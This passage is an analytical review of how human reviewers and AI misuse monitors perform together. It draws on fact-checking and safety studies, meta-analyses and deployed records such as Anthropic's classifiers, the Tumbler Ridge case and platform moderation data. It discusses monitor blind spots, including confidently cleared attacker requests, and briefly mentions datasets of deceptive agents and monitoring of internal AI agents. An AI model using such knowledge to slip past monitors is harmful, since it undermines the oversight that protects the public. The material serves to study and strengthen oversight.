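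On the 280 sentences, people corrected about 30 more errors than they introduced, a gain of 1.6 percentage points (30 out of 1,918). If people had decided every sentence, the pair would have done no better than the raters alone.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so 89.3% is probably a little too high. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI, and the 62% threshold worked again with new human ratings of the same sentences.

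### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They split raters into ten groups. One worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.

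| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Only the combination of search results and selected quotations improved raters' overall accuracy by more than chance could easily explain. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong.

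When only low-confidence cases are sent to people, giving the AI's verdict too much weight does harm, because people are the better detectors on those cases. A verdict that is right 60% of the time is weak evidence and should rarely override what a rater has found. Yet raters agreed with the AI on roughly 58% of these sentences without help and 74% after seeing its reasoning and verdict.

Seeing the AI's verdict clearly reduced raters' accuracy on the AI's errors only when the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score. When raters saw the verdict alone, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Raters who see a finished argument with citations have little reason to look for what it leaves out, and agreeing with it saves work. Raters who see only quotations have to reach their own conclusion, and the quotations can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong one from them.

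Raters followed wrong verdicts even though the display included a warning that the information could be misleading and the verdict incorrect. They also did so in a separate test, where the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for 80% accuracy. Showing raters two opposing arguments avoided this harm but didn't help them when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were together twice as long as any other kind of help.

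In misuse review, the equivalent of evidence-only help would be showing the reviewer the suspicious passages and relevant account history without the monitor's score or explanation.

AI verdicts don't always do this much harm. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a court may rule against a defendant who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The AI alone did better than unaided people on every legal requirement, but people using it did better than the AI alone on most of them. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. This is unusual, since across many fields a person and an AI working together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. One possible reason is that each requirement points to something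 specific a person can look for in the case file.

### What happened as raters gained practice

Jain and colleagues next collected enough evidence-aided ratings to take a majority vote. Using those votes for the 280 low-confidence sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But because they invited everyone who had taken part before, many of these raters had more practice than the unaided raters in the comparison.

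Results from a later round suggest that practice accounts for much of the gain. In that round, individual raters working unaided were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The combined system scored 90.3% when unaided raters decided the low-confidence sentences and 90.5% when evidence-aided raters did, so the evidence no longer made a meaningful difference.

Once raters had practice, showing them the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the low-confidence sentences. They were right 74.1% of the time unaided but only 70.0% with all of this information. The combined system then scored 88.9%, which was above the AI alone but below its score with unaided raters.

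Practised raters could probably find much of the same evidence themselves, so the AI's selection added less. Deferring to the AI could also reduce their accuracy more, because they had improved while the AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences.

Misuse reviewers do the same task every day, so the last round is probably a better guide to their work than the first. A company that tests a new display on recent recruits could adopt one that makes its experienced staff worse at the task.

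### Why routing by confidence worked in one study and not the other

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* also tested routing, which uses confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the raters'. It covered 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. For each combination, it reported the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the AI alone and the raters alone.

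Some combinations did improve results. Across all test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided raters beat Sonnet alone by about 0.9 points, but choosing perfectly between them would have gained 12 points.

Routing by confidence works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the fact-checking study, the 15% of items on which the AI was least confident contained nearly half of its mistakes. In the safety study, Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.73, and Gemini's with 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The signal was least reliable where people could have helped most. Across the three datasets on household plans, deceptive messages and suspicious agents, three routing methods all missed the same errors, which made up about 59% of those that people would have fixed. In the other five datasets,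 all three methods missed only 3% or 4% of such errors.

On those tasks, the AI was often wrong with full confidence. In 39 cases, Sonnet accepted an unsafe household plan in all five of its runs, and the router kept that answer although people would have corrected it. Repeating a question only reveals errors that vary from run to run.

People also have to do better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low, and in some tasks those cases are hard for everyone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave 1,886 items on knowledge, facts, long documents and deception to raters and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On a set of the AI's least confident items, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people only 28.4%. Routing low-confidence items to people gained 0.4 points on the main test set, too little to rule out chance. On the three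 deception datasets, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors.

The fact-checking study had other advantages. It used one kind of task and an AI trained for it, whereas the safety study pooled very different tasks to set its routing rules. It also measured the AI's uncertainty more finely, with fifty runs rather than five. Its threshold was chosen in hindsight, but that can't explain the whole difference, since the safety study's average also used the best rule in hindsight. The two studies don't come from rival groups, since Rishub Jain co-led the fact-checking study, led the safety study and worked on Xu and colleagues' study.

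Better confidence measures may help. In the safety study, a small model trained to predict when another AI's answers were wrong scored 0.73 on two deception datasets, compared with 0.62 for counting how often repeated runs agreed. But routing with it still didn't consistently beat the better single source.

Combining routing with AI help can undo the benefit of both. In one item, a trading AI told its manager that it had considered an insider tip, which the dataset labels honest. Sonnet wrongly classified this as deceptive, but with low enough confidence for a router to send the item to people. All three unaided raters answered correctly, while all three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers repeated its mistake.

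These results limit the earlier argument for sending reviewers only low-confidence flags. That design assumes that a monitor is more reliable when its confidence is high. But the monitor may confidently clear a careful attacker's harmless-looking request, and no reviewer would then see it. Before adopting the design, a company could take a sample of cases with known answers and count, at each confidence level, how many of the monitor's decisions reviewers correct and how many they change from right to wrong.

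### The few tests on misuse by users

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) study a subject closer to misuse review. They asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Each person saw 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law, for example by inciting crime or selling drugs. One group had no AI help, a second saw a single suggested legal provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions.

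For each person with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct, but it didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports and sometimes made them worse.

This result fits the fact-checking finding that giving people material for a decision is safer than giving them a ready-made answer. It differs from DeepMind's result, in which opposing arguments didn't help raters. The difference may come from the task, because choosing among similar laws requires comparing them, whereas a fact-checker mainly needs to find a reliable source. The law experiment also measured which law people chose, not whether they noticed that a post was illegal, and its AI was wrong half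 the time.

Showing reviewers only what the monitor missed might improve their decisions. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick out information that an existing recommendation doesn't reflect. They report that the model improved people's decisions in a controlled study of content moderation. In misuse review, such a tool might point a reviewer to the account's history when the monitor had used only the conversation.

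Spotting fake accounts is another form of misuse detection. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), a crowd's combined judgments correctly classified 64.5% of 305 accounts, more than any of the AI detectors did. The detectors generally caught a larger share of the bots but raised more false alarms, and one labelled every account a bot. All the detectors performed worse than they had in their original tests, partly because these bots adapted their behaviour.

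### When checking feels thorough

People who oversee AI agents often can't tell when their checks have failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents' work on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though the share of defects they found varied widely. A reviewer's confidence and the number of steps they took would therefore be poor guides to which dismissed flags need a second look.

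*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. The researchers designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The time saved could still help a team with a long queue of flags.

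Reviewers who see an AI's suggestions can also make the AI look more accurate than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some with a language model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Scoring models against these labels instead of labels from unaided people raised F1 scores by as much as 0.56 on some categories. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the hit rate with the share of "yes" answers that are correct. A company that measures its monitor by how many flags its reviewers uphold could overestimate the monitor's accuracy in the same way.

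## A meta-analysis of human and AI combinations

Some experiments found that people and AI did better together than either did alone, while others found that they did worse together than the AI did alone. A meta-analysis combines many such results to estimate an average effect and to see what changes it. The main one on this subject is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). On average, combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came from cases where the AI was better than the people.

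### What the meta-analysis measured

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only those that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to work out how much scores varied. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These covered 106 experiments and gave 370 results, since many experiments tested several conditions or measures. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, much as in open review.

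Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g so they could compare tasks with different scoring systems. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If people using an AI average 69%, the AI alone scores 73%, and participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is about −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

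Both g and d′ are measured in standard deviations, but g describes differences between people's scores, while d′ describes differences in evidence between cases. A g of −0.23 therefore can't be converted into a number of missed misuse cases.

The table gives the average effects, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Combination compared with | All 370 results | AI better alone (249 results) | People better alone (121 results) |
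|---|---|---|---|
| The better party alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | +0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| AI alone | +0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) | +2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |

(Where people were the better party, the first two rows describe the same comparison. They differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.)

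The overall loss of 0.23 depends heavily on how often the AI was better than the human, which was in two thirds of the results. Weighting the averages for the two cases (−0.54 when the AI was better and +0.46 when the human was) by the number of results gives −0.21, close to the published average. An even split would have given only −0.04. A company that knows whether its monitor or its reviewer is the better detector should therefore look at the column for its own situation.

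### Comparison with the under-weighting prediction

People giving AI too little weight would produce this pattern, because the combination can then do worse than a stronger AI detector alone but still gain from a weaker one. If people generally gave AI too much weight, the losses would appear where people were better. The gains there also show that a combination doesn't simply perform somewhere between its two members.

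The match doesn't prove that people under-weighted the AI, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared scores and didn't estimate weights. They suggest another explanation, that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Both could be true, but under-weighting alone could produce the same split.

Medical studies show similar results. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found that combinations of humans and AI outperformed either alone in three of seven studies. In the other four, the AI was better than the doctors, and the doctors failed to correct enough of its mistakes. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' separate meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, in which combinations outperformed either alone less often than expected.

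### Fake hotel reviews

One experiment in the meta-analysis used a task fairly close to misuse detection. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked people to tell real hotel reviews from fakes written by paid online workers. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

For every 100 reviews, people working with the AI got 14 more right than people alone, but four fewer than the AI alone. They must have spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected.

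The study's details suggest where the loss came from. Each person judged 30 reviews, and the "AI" was a set of prepared answers. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, two of five very short ones, and one of five with many exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was right 90% of the time. The 69% matches the result for the group that also saw a note beside each short or exclamatory review, giving the AI's accuracy on that kind of review.

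Participants who made full use of these notes could have done much better than the AI. There were only two possible answers, so reversing a verdict that is right 20% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time. Following the AI on ordinary reviews and reversing it on the others would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%.

Instead, participants got about 21 right. The notes didn't significantly improve their answers on the short and exclamatory reviews. If they got half of those ten right, they got only about 16 of the 20 ordinary reviews right, while copying the AI would have given them 19. They probably gave the AI too little weight where it was most reliable, perhaps partly because they saw it make more mistakes than they had been led to expect. These estimates are rough because each group had about 25 people.

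Cabrera and colleagues used the same design for classifying birds, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI and its notes. People who saw the AI's answers without the notes did worse than unaided people at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart, which suggests they trusted the AI too much there. In a third task, classifying satellite images, people alone were right about 90% of the time and the AI made no significant difference, so people who do better than an AI don't always gain from using it.

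### Whether feedback helps people use the AI

People can't easily learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (posted December 2025, revised August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined all 74 studies for features that might help people learn. They recorded whether people had practice, how many cases and sessions they completed, and whether they were given the right answer after their decisions. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Only 10 studies gave feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 results.

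The table shows how combinations did against the better party alone, according to the reanalysis.

| Results included | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Only those where the AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

Berger and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit a model with an effect than a model without one. The factor for feedback in general was only 2.4, which is weak evidence. When the AI gave explanations, the factor was 21, which is fairly strong evidence that results with and without feedback differed. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations.

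It is much less certain that feedback caused the improvement. None of the studies compared people who received feedback with otherwise similar people who didn't, so other differences between the studies could have caused it. Only 24 results, from four studies, involved both feedback and explanations, and the interval for their average gain includes zero. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

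The dot experiments fit this pattern. Participants learned the right answer after every image but got no explanation of the aid's verdicts, and they still did worse than the aid alone. Feedback may be more useful when an explanation lets people check something, such as whether the AI tends to be wrong when it relies on a particular phrase. Misuse reviewers often get explanations but seldom learn whether a case was really misuse. A company could provide some of that feedback by adding cases with known answers to the queue and telling reviewers afterwards how they did.

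### Newer AI systems

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older models built for one task. When a human and an AI worked together, their average loss compared with the better of the two alone was 0.56 in studies from 2020 and 0.47 in studies from 2021. The loss had disappeared in studies from 2022 and 2023, which averaged +0.01 and +0.11. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected better AI to remove the problem.

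Later evidence doesn't support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. Combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from 171 results in 54 experiments. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20.

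Where people were better than the AI, combinations in the newer studies no longer beat people alone by a wide margin, so the gains in the right-hand column of the first table may not carry over to generative AI. AI agents can make mistakes in this kind of work, and the human checks were small. However, a second AI system checked 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

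### Mixed tasks and lay participants

The tasks and results in the 2024 meta-analysis varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, for example, human-AI combinations beat the better of the human or the AI alone in 140 of 315 results.

The average loss was larger for tasks more like misuse review. On tasks with a yes-or-no answer, combinations did worse than the better party alone by 0.53 (0.31 to 0.76). On tasks with several possible categories they did about as well as the better party, and on creative tasks such as writing they did slightly better, though chance could explain this. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets people supply the ideas while AI fills in routine material. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

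Dividing the work in advance might help with decisions too, but only three of the 106 experiments tested this. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images on which it was predicted to be more reliable than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

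The 2024 figures don't show that professional reviewers would do better than the many participants who were online workers with no training in the task. The average loss was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts, although the interval for experts runs from a loss of 0.51 to a gain of 0.04. The experiment with professional radiologists also found that expertise didn't ensure good use of an AI's predictions.

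### Misses, false alarms and rare errors

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it can fall even when a reviewer is right to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. About 85% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis come from decision tasks scored by accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether a reviewer made this trade, or whether a combination's d′ fell or only its cutoff moved.

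In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early version of the paper made a related objection, arguing that people oversee AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare, serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. The editors asked for a response to this point in particular.

Vaccaro and colleagues replied that comparing the combination with people alone is appropriate where full automation is unacceptable. They also recommended that future studies measure the expected harm from each kind of error. They thus accepted the objection but didn't resolve it, because the experiments they had collected rarely measured this. A reviewer who prevents a few disasters could be worth having even if accuracy falls.

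### Choosing the better party afterwards

Researchers find out whether the human or the AI was better only after scoring both. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes this explicit by defining complementarity in terms of measured errors on a particular set of cases. A company choosing between a monitor and a reviewer in advance might pick the worse one, so the better of the two is a harder standard for the combination to beat than the one the company would have chosen.

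Picking the higher score after the test also favours whichever of the two, people or the AI, was lucky. Suppose that they are equally accurate and that chance typically moves each measured score by three percentage points. The higher score will then be about 1.7 points too high on average, so an equally accurate combination will appear to do worse. This bias is largest when people and the AI are closely matched. It can't explain much of the fake-review result, where the AI scored 18 points higher than people.

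Comparing every combination with the AI alone avoids this problem, because the baseline is fixed in advance. On average, combinations did better than the AI alone by 0.30, though the interval just includes zero. That average includes many experiments where the AI was much worse than people, so the loss of 0.53 in the middle column is more relevant to a company with good evidence that its monitor is better than its reviewers.

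Few studies provide that evidence. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* measured how well the AI did alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised experiments comparing people, AI and the two together, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

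## Records from deployed misuse monitoring

Published records of deployed monitoring rarely settle whether human reviewers make a monitor's detection better or worse. A company that monitors live conversations usually knows only what its monitor flagged and what its reviewers decided. Its records therefore show some false alarms but almost none of the misuse that nobody noticed. Researchers can count such misses in an experiment, where they know which cases are real, and a company could also collect the missing data.

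### What companies publish

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received one appeal for every 29 bans and granted about 11% of those appeals, overturning about 0.4% of its bans. The share of bans that were mistaken is probably higher, because some wrongly banned users won't have appealed, but the data don't provide an upper limit. Anthropic's enforcement figures also cover more than misuse, since it can ban people for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve.

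The same page lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Software that compares uploads with known images produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. These numbers don't show how much new material the classifier missed.

Anthropic (2026) has also published case studies of people who abused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, but these can only include cases it found. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers and its system for user reports, but the figures are in separate templates.

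None of these counts gives the joint hit rate, the share of all misuse that the monitor and reviewer catch together, and neither does Anthropic's description of its safeguards. According to that description, investigators also look for misuse that the classifiers overlook by watching social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for signs of abuse. This can uncover individual misses, but not how many there are.

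### A second stage that removed true flags

The closest published figures concern AI agents rather than users. A risk report Anthropic released in August 2026 describes how it monitors its staff's use of AI. An AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour, a second automated stage filters out likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining transcripts a week. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

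Whether such a loss lowers d′ depends on the first stage's false alarm rate. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of true cases and the second keeps 40% of those, so together they catch 38%. If the first stage has a false alarm rate of 1%, the second stage lowers d′ from 4.0 to 3.6. Raising the first stage's cutoff would remove as many false alarms and still catch 54% of true cases. If the false alarm rate is 10% instead, d′ hardly changes, and the second stage does about as well as a higher cutoff would.

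The hit rate also depends on how much traffic the monitor examines:

overall hit rate = share of cases examined × monitor's hit rate × share of true flags upheld

A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the monitor examined only 0.2% of one category of Anthropic's internal traffic. With that coverage, even a perfect monitor and a perfect reviewer would catch only one isolated case in 500. According to the post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI all happened in this category.

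### A nuclear-weapons classifier in tests and in live traffic

Anthropic developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The agency supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, to test the classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

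Together, these figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, whereas real attempts to get help with nuclear weapons are very rare. The test produced no false alarms, but if it included 100 harmless prompts, that result would still be consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 3%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. If there were 100 real attempts among them, more than 90% of the flags would be false.

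The hit rate may not carry over to live traffic either. Anthropic based the artificial prompts on examples from the NNSA and refined the classifier over repeated rounds of testing. The result therefore measures how well the classifier recognises the kinds of request the agency expected, but a real attacker may ask for something else.

When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations in live traffic that were only about those events. A second automated step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. This fits the theory that a second check helps most when it uses evidence the first one lacked. But Anthropic doesn't report live error rates for either step, or whether the second step also labelled any real misuse as harmless.

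The classifier also caught some Anthropic red-teamers (people who test a system by attacking it) who didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the artificial prompts because the red-teamers weren't writing for this classifier. To calculate a hit rate, Anthropic would also have to count the attempts the classifier missed.

### A search of contractors' conversations

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers hadn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on those platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and flag logging, so no flags reached a reviewer. The joint hit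 rate on this traffic was therefore zero, however good the classifiers and reviewers were.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old transcripts for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk.

| Source of flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
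| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

In the 92 transcripts they read, staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful contained information with both harmless and harmful uses.

Setting aside most of the red-teaming transcripts seems reasonable, because red-teamers write harmful prompts for their job. But Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. That person's requests would have looked like the other red-teamers'. A random sample of 30 is a weak check for such a case. Even if 34 of the 378 transcripts were real misuse, the sample would have about a 5% chance of containing none.

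The bigger uncertainty is about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't flag. Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions any human check of those. If nobody checked them, the search was a form of confirm-only review, and the strength of the clean result as evidence depends on Sonnet 5's hit rate. Anthropic could estimate that rate from the red-teaming transcripts if it knows how many sessions deliberately asked for dangerous biological information. The share of those sessions that Sonnet 5 flagged would indicate how well it detects obvious attempts.

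Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects that building a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained help. That argument is stronger than the clean search because it depends less on what Sonnet 5 detected. Still, Anthropic wrote that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

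### Tumbler Ridge: detecting misuse and reporting it

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker then killed an educator and five students at a school before dying by suicide. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. It banned the account but didn't tell the police, and the attacker later used a second account.

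British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court on 21 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, the lawsuit alleges that a warning to police could have prevented the shooting. It also alleges that safety staff recommended contacting police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, a claim based on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

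Some of the evidence isn't public. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that the company also declined to answer questions from a journalist who has read large parts of that history, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

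Detection worked for the first account, which OpenAI's systems flagged and the company banned. The dispute is about whether OpenAI should also have called the police, a decision that needs its own cutoff. Far more people break a chatbot's rules on violent content than go on to attack anyone, and a mistaken police report can do more harm than a mistaken ban. Both are reasons to require stronger evidence for a report than for a ban. But failing to report a real attacker can have terrible consequences, which is a reason to require less evidence. A company has to weigh these harms however good its monitor is. OpenAI has since changed its rules and says it would now refer the first account to the police.

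OpenAI may have failed to detect the second account, either because its systems never flagged it or because a reviewer dismissed a correct flag. The public evidence can't establish which happened, or rule out that OpenAI saw the danger and chose not to report it. A banned user's new account also lacks the history that made the old one suspicious. OpenAI says it has improved its detection of banned users who return.

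The case can't show how often such failures happen. The public knows about it because it ended in killings. A fair assessment would also have to include accounts that OpenAI flagged but didn't report and whose owners never hurt anyone.

### Harmful posts that platforms missed

Social media posts are often public, so outside researchers can look for what a platform's moderation missed. They can't do this with private chatbot conversations.

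Majumdar, Paul and colleagues checked 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). Bluesky attaches warning labels to posts. Software labels six kinds of content, such as pornography and self-harm, and human moderators label rudeness, intolerance and threats. The study used four samples of 1,000 posts each, and the table covers three of them.

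| Sample | Labelled by Bluesky | Judged unsafe by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Posts that Bluesky had labelled | 100% | 83.7% |
| Unlabelled posts most similar to labelled ones | 0% | 34.6% |

Someone who checked only the labelled posts would find that most labels were right but learn nothing about the unsafe posts Bluesky missed. In the random sample, Bluesky had labelled six posts, and the researchers judged 27 unsafe. Even if all six labels were correct, Bluesky had labelled only 22% of the unsafe posts. The paper's results give a lower hit rate of 12%.

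The researchers picked unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones, so the 34.6% is not the share of all unlabelled posts that are unsafe. "Unsafe" also includes nudity and rudeness, so a missed post isn't necessarily dangerous.

Google's Gemini 3.5, working alone with Bluesky's policy, caught 67% of the unsafe random posts, and 55% of its flags were correct. Much of its large apparent advantage over Bluesky's combination of software and people may come from the cutoff. Gemini's d′ is about 2.6, while Bluesky's is between 2.1 and 2.5 with the usual half-case correction for having no false alarms. The sample contains too few unsafe posts to establish that the two differ in sensitivity. The study also didn't compare Bluesky's moderators with its software, so whether the people helped is unknown.

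*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample. Trained native speakers checked 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, whether or not Twitter had acted on them. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. They were about 2.6 percentage points more likely than other tweets to have disappeared, a difference that could be due to chance.

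No AI model that Tonneau and colleagues tested could classify hate speech reliably, but the best ones were good at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so about 95% of that top group was not hate speech. These figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.9, close to that of the monitor in the earlier worked examples.

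The researchers then simulated a system in which people review tweets in order of a score that combines predicted hatefulness with early engagement, such as likes. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of such engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

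In this simulation, much of the hate speech gets through because nobody has time to read it, so adding reviewers improves detection. The simulation can't show whether reviewers make good use of the AI's scores, because Twitter's own moderators took no part in it.

### What flagged cases alone can reveal

A company that checks only flagged cases will overestimate its hit rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are misuse, the monitor flags 84 of them, and reviewers uphold 70. If the company rechecks every flag, it will find the 14 that reviewers wrongly dismissed and calculate a hit rate of 70 out of 84, or 83%. The true rate is 70%, because the monitor didn't flag the other 16 cases.

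Flagged cases can still show part of the reviewer's effect. In confirm-only review, a company can compare the pair with the monitor alone by rechecking a random sample of dismissed flags with a more reliable method, such as a longer investigation by senior staff. True flags in the sample are hits the reviewer lost, and false flags are false alarms the reviewer removed.

If the monitor produces a score, the company can also test whether raising the cutoff would have been better than adding the reviewer. A higher cutoff only removes existing flags, so the company can count how many true flags would remain after removing as many false ones as the reviewer did. It would also need to recheck a sample of the flags the reviewer upheld.

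In open review, the company also has to recheck unflagged cases that the reviewer called misuse. Cases where the monitor and the final decision agree don't affect the comparison.

These checks can't show how much misuse the monitor and reviewer together miss overall, what their combined d′ is, or whether the reviewer would do better alone. To find these out, a company needs information about cases that neither the monitor nor the reviewer acted on.

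### Random samples and planted cases

Staff can look for misses by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but the sample has to be very large. In the example above, about 8,330 unflagged conversations contain 16 cases of misuse, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two. Finding two is consistent with about two to 60 misses in total, so the monitor's hit rate could be between 58% and 98%.

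A company can find more misuse in the same amount of reading by sampling suspicious cases more heavily. In the Bluesky study, unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones were roughly 15 times as likely to be unsafe as random unlabelled posts. The company can correct for the uneven sampling if it records each case's chance of selection. It should still include some random cases, because a careful attacker's conversation may not resemble anything the monitor has flagged.

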